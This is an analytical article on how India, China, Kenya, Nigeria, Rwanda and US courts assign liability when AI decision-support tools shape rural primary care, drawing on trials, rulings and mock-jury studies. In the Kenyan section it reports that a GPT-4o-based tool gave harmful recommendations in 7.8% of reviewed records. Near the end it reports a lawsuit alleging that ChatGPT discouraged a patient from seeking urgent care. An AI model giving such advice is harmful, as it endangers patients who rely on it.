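The most useful part for a rural clinic is the procedure for consultations started by a health worker, a term that covers nurses, midwives and the mid-level practitioners who run village centres. The worker sees the patient first, decides that a doctor is needed, explains the limits of a remote consultation and obtains consent. The doctor then confirms the patient's identity and consent and listens to the worker's account, which the patient can add to. If the doctor needs a test, they can pause the consultation until the result arrives. If a physical examination is essential, the doctor must wait until someone can do one. Afterwards the worker supplies the prescribed medicine and explains how to take it.

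The same arrangement underlies eSanjeevani, India's public telemedicine service, which links village health centres to doctors in larger facilities. Its decision-support tool suggests possible diagnoses, and the doctor makes the final choice. This fits the guidelines, under which software may "assist and support" a doctor in evaluating, diagnosing or managing a patient, but a platform based on AI may not counsel patients or prescribe for them. Only a registered doctor may do either, and the doctor must communicate with the patient directly. The regulator can blacklist a platform that breaks the rules, after which no doctor may use it.

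The clause does not mention software that helps the health worker. Suppose a tool shows the worker a low risk rating for a patient before any doctor is involved. The tool seems to comply, because it has neither counselled the patient nor prescribed anything. But the guidelines let the worker judge whether to call a doctor, so the rating may determine whether the worker calls one.

The rule on emergencies has a similar weakness, because it applies only once the doctor has recognised the emergency. The doctor must then give first-aid advice through the worker, guide the patient's referral and tell the patient to see a doctor in person as soon as possible. If the physician in the chest-pain case had treated the pain as an emergency, the patient could not simply have gone home after the video call. But a "low risk" rating makes a doctor less likely to recognise an emergency.

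The guidelines clearly define doctors' responsibility but give little detail about anyone else's. A doctor who prescribes remotely has the same professional accountability as one who prescribes in person. When one doctor asks another for advice, the first remains the treating doctor and is responsible for the treatment. This rule would settle the American argument over who was in charge if both clinicians were doctors. But the nurse practitioner would count as a health worker in India, so the physician on the screen would most likely be the treating doctor.

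Doctors are not responsible for a breach of confidentiality if there is reasonable evidence that the technology or another person caused it, though they should take reasonable care in hiring the service. No similar exception protects a doctor who relies on a wrong suggestion from a decision-support tool, and no clause requires the developer to compensate the patient. The doctor would have to argue that a competent colleague would also have trusted the tool.

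### China: follow-up visits only, and an institution that answers for them

China regulates the institution more than the individual doctor. Under the national measures on internet diagnosis and treatment, *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）*, only a licensed medical institution may treat patients online, using its own registered doctors and mainly for follow-up of some common and chronic diseases. An institution that wants to use doctors registered elsewhere must apply for internet hospital status under companion measures, *互联网医院管理办法（试行）*. Every internet hospital must belong to a physical institution or be set up with the support of one.

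In February 2022, the National Health Commission and the administration for traditional Chinese medicine jointly issued the detailed rules in *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022). A patient must provide records that contain a definite diagnosis, and the doctor must decide whether the visit is a follow-up. If it is a first visit, or the patient's condition has changed, the doctor must stop the consultation at once and direct the patient to a physical institution. A doctor who works for an internet hospital outside their main workplace registers or files under the rules of the place where that hospital is located. The patient's location, which determines licensing in the United States, does not affect where the doctor registers or files.

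If the patient with chest pain had sought the consultation online, these rules would have ended it within minutes because the pain was new. That would have been safer for him if he could reach a hospital. But someone with a new symptom in a village without a doctor can't get a diagnosis online under these rules.

Two articles deal with AI. One requires doctors to verify their identity before each session and bars other people and AI software from impersonating or replacing them. The other requires the treating doctor to issue prescriptions personally and strictly forbids using AI to generate them automatically. The October 2021 draft already included the ban on substitutes, as the National Health Commission's *New rules in pipeline to overhaul e-healthcare* (2021) reported.

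Commercial abuse seems to have been as much of a concern as clinical error. Software that writes prescriptions on demand would be very useful to a company that profits from selling drugs. The draft also prohibited companies from using online consultations to sell prescription drugs. The final rules forbid anyone to supply a drug before the doctor has prescribed it, and forbid institutions to tie medical staff's income to drug revenue.

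It is unclear whether the ban on automatic prescriptions covers one that software drafts and a doctor then reads, corrects and signs. The doctor has arguably issued it personally, but the software has also generated it. The question matters for busy online clinics, where a doctor may approve a draft in seconds. India's wording is easier to apply because it permits AI to assist and restricts only who may deliver the final prescription.

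The commission did, however, encourage provinces to use AI to supervise internet care. To provide data for this, each institution must connect to a provincial platform that collects prescriptions, complaints and adverse events, among other things. Institutions must also keep medical records for at least 15 years and the text, audio or video of consultations for at least three, so a patient who suspects an error would have a recording to rely on.

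China's 2022 rules apply only to treatment over the internet. They do not cover a village doctor who consults an AI tool while seeing a patient in person, so China's later campaign to put AI tools into county and village clinics does not contradict them.

Liability falls first on the institution. An internet hospital with its own licence is legally responsible for its work. If the internet hospital is only a second name for a physical hospital, the physical hospital is responsible. Other partners, such as a technology company, are liable under the terms of their cooperation agreement. Ordinary law on medical accidents and disputes governs the patient's claim.

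An institution is easier for a patient to find than an individual doctor, and more likely to be able to pay. The weak point is the institution's agreement with the technology company. A large city hospital can insist that the company pay for errors in the software, but a county hospital that signs the company's standard contract may end up bearing the whole loss.

### The case for keeping a doctor between the software and the patient

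India and China wrote these limits before chatbots could hold a convincing medical conversation. Some later evidence supports the limits. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that language models, the technology behind chatbots, are not yet safe for sorting urgent from non-urgent patients with little or no clinician involvement. They cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given well-prepared case descriptions, but in less than 34.5% when participants described the problem in conversation. People who used the models did no better than people without them.

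They explain that a good history depends on the questions asked. A patient with a sudden, severe headache may not think to mention that it peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor is trained to ask about this, but Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the models were not trained to look for a dangerous fact that nobody had mentioned.

The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study also compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, not with people who had seen a doctor. In a village with no doctor, AI advice should be compared with the care people get now, and banning it has a downside there too. Still, the finding is a reason to value India's arrangement, in which a health worker examines the patient and can supply what the patient leaves out.

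### Kenya: a tool that checks every visit

The best evidence about AI in primary care where physicians are scarce comes from Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most primary care there. Michigan Public (2026) compares them to nurse practitioners because they see patients on their own. Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi, employs more than 100 of them in 16 clinics.

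Penda's decision-support tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open or ignore, or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red warning, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

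*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treating clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions in the later randomised trial of the tool. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the product was outside its remit, a result that resembles the American exemption for decision-support software. But a trial's protocol does not bind a court, and an injured patient might still bring a claim against Penda, which employed the clinicians and deployed the tool.

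| | Who may treat remotely | What AI may do | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Any registered doctor, for patients anywhere in the country | Assist the doctor, but not counsel or prescribe | The treating doctor |
| China | Doctors working through a licensed institution, mainly for follow-up | No replacing the doctor or automatically generating prescriptions | The institution, with partners liable under their agreement |
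| Kenya (Penda trial) | Not tested, as clinicians saw patients in person | Check the clinician's notes and warn of errors | The clinical officer |

None of these arrangements provides for a patient who is harmed by the tool when the clinician acted reasonably. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health discussed a no-fault fund that would compensate such patients whether or not anyone was careless. Neither the Indian nor the Chinese rules create such a fund. If the clinician was not negligent, the patient must find grounds for a claim against the developer in another branch of law or bear the loss.

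### Whether clinicians catch the tool's mistakes

Making clinicians responsible is reasonable only if they can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have studied whether they can in three studies at Penda.

The least reassuring study reviewed an earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had a panel of physicians examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of them appeared in the clinician's final notes. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the most common problem was inappropriate medication, followed by omitting an important possible diagnosis. They also report that follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

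The tool also completely removed a risk found in the clinician's first notes in 118 records. On those figures, it probably did more good than harm. But a malpractice court looks at one patient at a time, so a clinician who followed harmful advice could not use as a defence the fact that the same software had helped someone else.

Penda's quality team had already audited this version, scoring 100 randomly chosen outputs and finding none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones less than once in a thousand attempts, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. Either the two groups of reviewers defined harm differently or the cases had changed. A small rural clinic could hope to review only about 100 cases, so finding no unsafe outputs in such an audit should not give its managers much confidence.

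Korom and colleagues then studied the redesigned tool, which checks every visit automatically. From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and a panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect.

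How Penda achieved this matters for liability. In the first month, clinicians with the tool resolved only slightly more red warnings than those without it, whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Penda then began to track how often each clinician left a warning unresolved. Managers coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues, and clinicians left warnings unresolved less often.

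A clinician in that position still makes the final decision, but an employer is measuring how often it differs from the software's advice. If a clinician gives in to a wrong red warning, part of the blame arguably belongs to the managers who discouraged disagreement. A patient's lawyer could also use the records to show that a warning appeared at a certain minute and that the clinician clicked past it, which is clearer evidence than a missed diagnosis usually left before such tools.

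The later randomised trial followed patients more closely. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Per 1,000 patients, the true effect could plausibly lie between 13 fewer failures and one more.

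So the tool does not seem to have a large effect on patients' short-term health. A modest benefit is still possible, because Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Penda's routine audits may have left less room for the tool to improve care than there would be elsewhere, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model.

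The results on red warnings are the most telling for the question of responsibility. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians in the earlier review had accepted harmful advice, whereas these clinicians often failed to act fully on sound advice. Either mistake could be negligence, and making clinicians responsible does not make them better at telling sound advice from harmful advice.

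All these clinics belonged to one private network, and almost all were in the city. They had laboratories, pharmacies, a quality team and an IT department that could rewrite the software when it became slow. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care. The trial therefore offers little guidance on treating chest pain in a clinic ninety minutes from a cardiologist.

### Health workers with less training

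In much of rural Africa, the person using such a tool would have less training than a clinical officer. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied community health extension workers in Nigeria, who hold a three-year diploma. Officially they work under a nurse or doctor, but in rural health posts they may be the main provider. But the study took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano.

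Its design solves a problem with the earlier Penda studies, whose reviewers saw only written notes. Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then assessed the patient independently and provided all the treatment. Later the physician rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which one the AI had influenced. The full sample contained 660 visits, but the researchers used only 491 for the ratings because of an early error in the ordering of the plans.

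The workers liked the tool, and its feedback led them to revise the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback also led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia.

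This makes the earlier results from Penda's notes harder to interpret. A language model is good at making a plan look complete and consistent, and a reviewer who sees only the plan may rate it more highly for that. Penda's staff had more training than those in the other setting, and its tool had been adjusted locally for months, so the fall in errors in Nairobi may well be real. But a court faces the same difficulty as the academic reviewers, because it judges a visit years later, largely from the notes, and notes written with AI may make the care look better than it was.

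The Nigerian study also measured how well the workers filtered the advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers accepted about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at accepting the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Their training for the study had warned them that the feedback might be wrong and told them to adopt only what they agreed with. If that instruction has so little effect, it is hard to justify a rule that places the whole loss on workers because they were free to disagree.

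The Kano study did not test such a rule, because a physician treated every patient. The researchers chose this arrangement for ethical reasons. India has a similar requirement, under which the worker can prepare the case but a doctor must prescribe. This arrangement makes care safer in clinics that can reach a doctor for every patient, but the tool then saves less of the doctor's time.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in rural areas of four Rwandan districts and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. Such a test measures a model's clinical knowledge, but each written question already contains the facts that the worker thought important.

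A second Rwandan study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), sets out a plan to use 800 real consultations, half in Nyabihu, a largely rural district, and half in Musanze, which is partly rural. Village workers record the conversation on a smartphone. Software transcribes it and translates it from Kinyarwanda into English, and a language model then decides whether to refer the patient to a health facility, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Panels of Rwandan general practitioners judge whether the worker and the model were right about referral. The design fits rural care well, because referral is often the most important decision a village worker makes, and it was the decision that went wrong in the chest-pain case.

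The model's output did not influence treatment in this study, so the workers' responsibility did not change. Rwandan community health workers have little formal clinical training and follow a national decision algorithm, on paper or in an app. At present, a worker who has followed the algorithm can point to it if a patient comes to harm. In actual use, if a language model advised sending a patient to hospital and the algorithm did not, the worker would have to either ignore a warning or depart from the national procedure. The health ministry could settle this before deployment by stating which of the two prevails, since it would be unfair to leave the choice to the person with the least training.

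## 2019 to 2026: what courts and mock juries show about blame

When an AI tool contradicts the national algorithm, a Rwandan health worker has to choose between them, and may have to defend that choice if the patient is harmed. American lawyers analysed the same problem for physicians before most clinics had such a tool. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) imagined an AI system that recommends a chemotherapy dose, and asked when a physician would be liable for following or rejecting the recommendation. Because there was almost no case law on medical AI, they reasoned from ordinary malpractice law.

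### Eight ways to follow or reject advice

Price and colleagues varied whether the advice matched the standard of care, whether it was right for the patient, and whether the physician followed it.

| The tool's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician | Patient | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Does well | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injured | Yes |
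| Standard care | No | Follows | Injured | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Does well | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | Does well | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injured | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Injured | Yes |
| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | Does well | No |

In half of the rows nobody is hurt, so there is no claim. In the other half, the physician is liable whenever the patient did not receive standard care, whatever the tool advised. A physician who gives the usual dose is therefore not liable even if the tool correctly recommended a better one, and one who gives an unusual dose cannot use the tool's advice as a defense.

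Legally, the safest way to use AI is therefore "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", a phrase that Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes from the article. But Price and colleagues recognized that the better a tool becomes, the more often its advice will differ from a physician's own, and that a physician who fears a lawsuit will reject the advice that could have improved care.

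### Whether confirming usual care is still safest

Leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured clinical tests, so physicians who use AI only for confirmation give up more of its benefit than before. The legal advice has changed less. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the article, told Medical Economics (2025) that confirmation is still the safest use "for now", though she expects jurors to start seeing AI advice as the reasonable choice even when it departs from traditional care.

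The standard of care depends on what competent professionals do, so a tool's superior test results do not change the standard until enough professionals follow the tool. Many courts also protect clinicians who follow a respectable minority of the profession, which would protect late adopters for years. The American Law Institute's revised wording weakens that protection in states that adopt it, because it lets a jury find customary practice itself inadequate. A patient whose physician overrode a demonstrably better tool would have a stronger case in those states.

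The table also fits treatment much better than diagnosis. A clinician can tell in advance whether a dose is standard. In diagnosis, a scan either shows bleeding or does not, and the standard of care concerns how carefully the radiologist looked. If software marks a spot the radiologist passed over, ignoring the mark is not obviously "usual care", since a competent colleague might have looked again. For diagnosis, it is probably safer to recheck whenever the tool's finding differs from the clinician's.

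### What patients have had to prove in court

Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed 803 court cases in the research behind their 2024 brief for Stanford HAI. They studied 51 decisions about physical injuries, some from outside health care. Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* explains that they included conventional software because few court cases had involved AI. The medical cases were of three main kinds.

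In some cases, the software managed care or resources. The plaintiffs in *Lowe v. Cerner* said that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court upheld their claim of defective design. In other cases, a device malfunctioned or someone set it up incorrectly. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an infusion pump delivered a lethal dose of morphine after someone made a mistake reprogramming it. In the remaining cases, which are the closest to the chest-pain case, a clinician consulted software before making a decision.

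A patient who sues a clinician over such a decision must show that it was unreasonable to follow the software's advice or to depart from it. This is hard to prove because a model may work well for most patients and badly for a few, and the clinician may have had no reason to think this patient was one of the few. A patient who sues the developer must usually show how and why the software went wrong, not just that it produced an error.

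The 51 decisions are a small and unusual sample because most malpractice claims settle or fail without a written judgment. The review is therefore better evidence of which arguments courts accept than of how often patients win. Mello and Guha also found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering screen could influence a case about a risk model that nobody can fully explain.

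### Why developers are hard to sue

Alabama's Supreme Court decided the case closest to rural practice, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, in 2023. Two family physicians who owned a clinic in the small city of Albertville licensed a heart-screening program from a Texas company. The program gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed that result, and the patient died weeks later.

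The physicians could face trial over the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer independently. The family's negligence claim against the developer failed, partly because the developer's licence, to which the patient was not a party, gave the physicians the final decision, and partly because the company was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

The developer has a strong defence when a clinician stands between the software and the patient. Courts have long accepted a similar defence for prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that adequately warns the physician generally need not warn the patient. The defence makes sense if the clinician could have checked the software's advice. It is much weaker for an opaque risk score, because a family physician or nurse practitioner cannot test the score, even though they can overrule it.

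The uncertain legal status of software is another obstacle, because most courts have treated medical software as a service that informs a professional rather than a product. In one case outside medicine, a court dismissed design-defect claims because an algorithm was not a product and because liability might infringe free speech. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so the law varies by state.

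If the court accepts that the tool is a product, the patient in most states still has to show a safer alternative design. For a drug-ordering screen, an expert can point to the misleading part and show how to redraw it. For a risk model, the expert might need the training data, the model and another model that performs better on similar patients, and the developer controls most of this. One wrong rating is weak evidence of a defect, since a good model is also wrong about some patients.

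Federal preemption probably protects few developers of AI devices from state claims, because nearly all of these devices came to market through the FDA's 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state claims about a device with only this clearance, because the process concerns equivalence to an older product, not safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked state claims about the safety of a device that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court has not ruled on the intermediate route, De Novo, through which the FDA authorised the retinal device IDx-DR.

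### New cases up to late 2026

*Sampson* is still the standard example. In November, Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reported that experts saw few established precedents even in radiology, where AI is widely used. The law firm Hogan Lovells also finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers in its review, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

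*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a different view from Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis. He says courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may be true of AI in general, but the only medical case in the article is *Sampson*, in which the developer was not liable.

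A suit filed in July 2026 concerns a chatbot that a patient used directly, with no clinician in between. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, as reported in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). If the case goes far enough, the court may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product and what its maker owes the user. A ruling for Winters would help the chest-pain patient only a little, because the developer of the tool used in that patient's care could still blame the two professionals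 who made the decision.

England has no leading case either. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

### Mock jurors and the choice to follow the tool

Because there are so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the chemotherapy example on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the non-standard one was 4,500 mg. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI system recommended one of the doses and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in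 every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. About a third failed comprehension checks, leaving 1,356 people in the main analysis. Including the others did not change the results.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay jury in such cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher rating in the table means a more reasonable decision, and so a lower risk of liability.

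| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave non-standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

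In 2020, participants rated accepting the tool's advice to give an unusual dose as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in the later samples the two were statistically equivalent. Price and colleagues had predicted that a physician who accepted unusual advice would be liable, while one who rejected it and gave standard care would be safe. Participants favored both standard care and following the tool, so they rated a physician who did both well and a physician who did neither worst, or close to it.

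Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 points in 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the later study worded its question differently, but people may also have become less impressed by AI.

Tobia and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the design. The patient always came to harm, so the advice was wrong whenever the physician followed it and right whenever the physician rejected it. Some participants may have judged the physician who rejected the advice more harshly because it turned out to be right, rather than because of any view about following AI.

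### When AI sees what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University studied blame for a missed diagnosis rather than for a treatment. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The figures show how many sided with the patient.

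| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. The share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was nearly 17 percentage points higher when AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. When AI had missed it too, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people may assume AI "gets everything perfect".

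Error rates changed the result in the brain case. It is easier to forgive a radiologist for dismissing an alarm that is wrong half the time, and such a rate is realistic, since nearly half of all referrals in the earlier IDx-DR calculation were unnecessary. The effect was smaller in the cancer case, where the percentage fell from 78.7% to 73.1%. With about 136 people in each version, that drop could easily be chance, so a defence lawyer should not count on it.

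Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

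The second radiologist missed the bleed twice, yet seemed less blameworthy, presumably because reading a scan twice looks careful. A first reading without AI may also improve care, since it gives the radiologist an independent view, but this study did not measure that. It also tested only a case in which the AI was right, whereas the chest-pain tool was wrong.

A rural clinic could easily adopt this method by having the nurse practitioner write down her own estimate of the patient's risk before opening the tool, then record why she agreed or disagreed with its rating. Penda Health's software in Kenya already works in roughly this order, because it comments only after the clinician has filled in a field. But the record would hurt her if her first estimate was "high" and she lowered it after seeing the tool's answer.

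### How far hypothetical verdicts can be trusted

All these participants read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts for both sides and instructions from a judge, and then deliberate together. Expert witnesses would probably make the largest difference, because they tell the jury what competent clinicians do. More than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the case involved no AI, whereas physicians win most malpractice trials in the United States. The percentages should therefore not be taken as forecasts of verdicts, but the differences between versions are more believable because participants received their versions at random.

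The experiments also leave out the hardest parts of a claim. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute, and none of these studies had participants decide how much the defendant should pay. Most claims never reach a jury, though lawyers settle them with a likely verdict in mind. No experiment involved a nurse practitioner, a clinic without specialists or a physician working by video. Jurors might be more forgiving of a clinic with few resources, or they might think that a clinician so far from help should have been more careful.

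Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim cites, also noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this happens because the physician appears to control the technology, and they say it shifts undue responsibility onto physicians.

### The standard of care where resources are scarce

Nineteenth-century American courts compared a village doctor only with doctors in similar places, a principle called the locality rule. Most states now expect the same knowledge and skill everywhere, but let a jury consider which equipment, staff and specialists were available. In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), Mississippi's Supreme Court explicitly separated skill from resources. A rural physician must be as competent as physicians elsewhere in the United States, but need not provide a scanner that the town does not have.

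Scarce resources are a limited excuse. A competent clinician who lacks a test should know that the patient needs it and send the patient to a place that has it. Distance can make that decision harder, because a needless transfer takes up a day of the patient's time and may take the county's only ambulance out of service. Distance can also make the decision more urgent, since a patient who gets worse at home is ninety minutes from treatment.

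A decision-support tool does not fit neatly into this division, because it is a resource that provides something like knowledge. A remote clinic can buy software much more easily than it can recruit a cardiologist. As such tools become cheap and common, "we had no specialist" may become a weaker defence for a clinic that did not use one of them. Stanford HAI warns that courts or patients could eventually regard a failure to adopt new tools as harmful. That seems some way off for small clinics, since many of the smallest hospitals still had no predictive AI in 2024.

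A clinician's reliance on a tool has to be reasonable, even when no specialist is available. A court would probably ask whether the developer intended the tool for this kind of patient and user, whether she entered the right data, and whether anything in front of her contradicted the tool's rating. The lack of a specialist would help her argue that she had few other options, but it would not help if the patient was sweating and grey while the screen showed "low risk".

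Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* uses a teaching case about a hospital tool that scans 60 factors in a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Nurses had previously screened every patient at the start of each shift. If a hospital drops that check when it adopts the tool, nobody may be looking for sepsis in a patient whom the tool misses. The patient would then have a claim about the hospital's decision as well as the nurse's. A clinic with five employees is especially exposed to that claim because it might buy the tool to save time on such checks.

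### Who pays: federal cover, insurance and contracts

Many rural patients use community health centres that receive federal grants. Under laws of 1992 and 1995, the government can treat such a centre and its staff as federal employees in malpractice claims. An injured patient then cannot sue the nurse practitioner or the centre, and must instead file a claim with the federal health department and, if that fails, sue the United States. State law still defines negligence, but a federal judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

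This makes the jury experiments less relevant to a large part of rural care. The German physicians may be a better guide because they judged the case as experts, and they were more lenient than laypeople. However, no experiment has tested how American judges react to AI advice.

The cover has gaps that matter for remote care. The centre must apply for it every year. The cover includes employees, but it includes part-time contractors only in a few fields, such as family medicine. It generally excludes physicians who work through a separate company. A cardiologist who sees the clinic's patients by video for two hours a week would usually need private insurance. Being a "rural health clinic" under Medicare does not by itself qualify a clinic for the cover. The federal cover does not protect the developer, whom the patient can still sue in the ordinary way.

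Other clinics and clinicians buy malpractice insurance. Price and colleagues advised physicians in 2019 to check how their insurers treat medical AI, and the advice is still sound. A policy may cover a clinician's professional judgment but exclude an unapproved use of software. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a remote physician who leaves a telehealth company needs coverage for claims made later.

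The contract with the developer determines who finally bears the loss. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to pay the other's losses from certain claims. Mello and Guha recommend that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for misuse or poor deployment. They think buyers can get these terms because many developers are competing for customers.

A small clinic often takes the tool that comes with its record system, on the vendor's standard terms, and has no lawyer to read them. Medical Economics (2025) notes that vendor contracts and indemnities can shift liability long before a case reaches court. For example, a clinic might pay $20,000 a year for a tool under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a patient then won $1 million from the clinic, the clinic could recover at most $20,000 from the developer, even if the software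 was entirely to blame. If the clinic had also promised to indemnify the developer, it might have to pay the developer's legal costs too.

Insurance may not fill that gap, because many policies exclude liability that the insured took on by contract. Federal cover does not fill it either, because it applies to negligence in care and not to contractual promises. *Sampson* shows that the licence can also weaken the patient's claim. Clinics could negotiate through a state network or a group of rural hospitals. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the American Medical Association's liability proposals target vendors' indemnity clauses.

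### The medical boards: the physician answers

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a policy that holds physicians ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. Under the policy, a physician who follows AI advice should be able to explain why, and one who applies no human judgment to it breaches a professional duty. The policy does not bind state medical boards or courts. It concerns professional discipline, so it does not decide who compensates a patient. A patient's lawyer could still cite it as evidence of what the profession expects.

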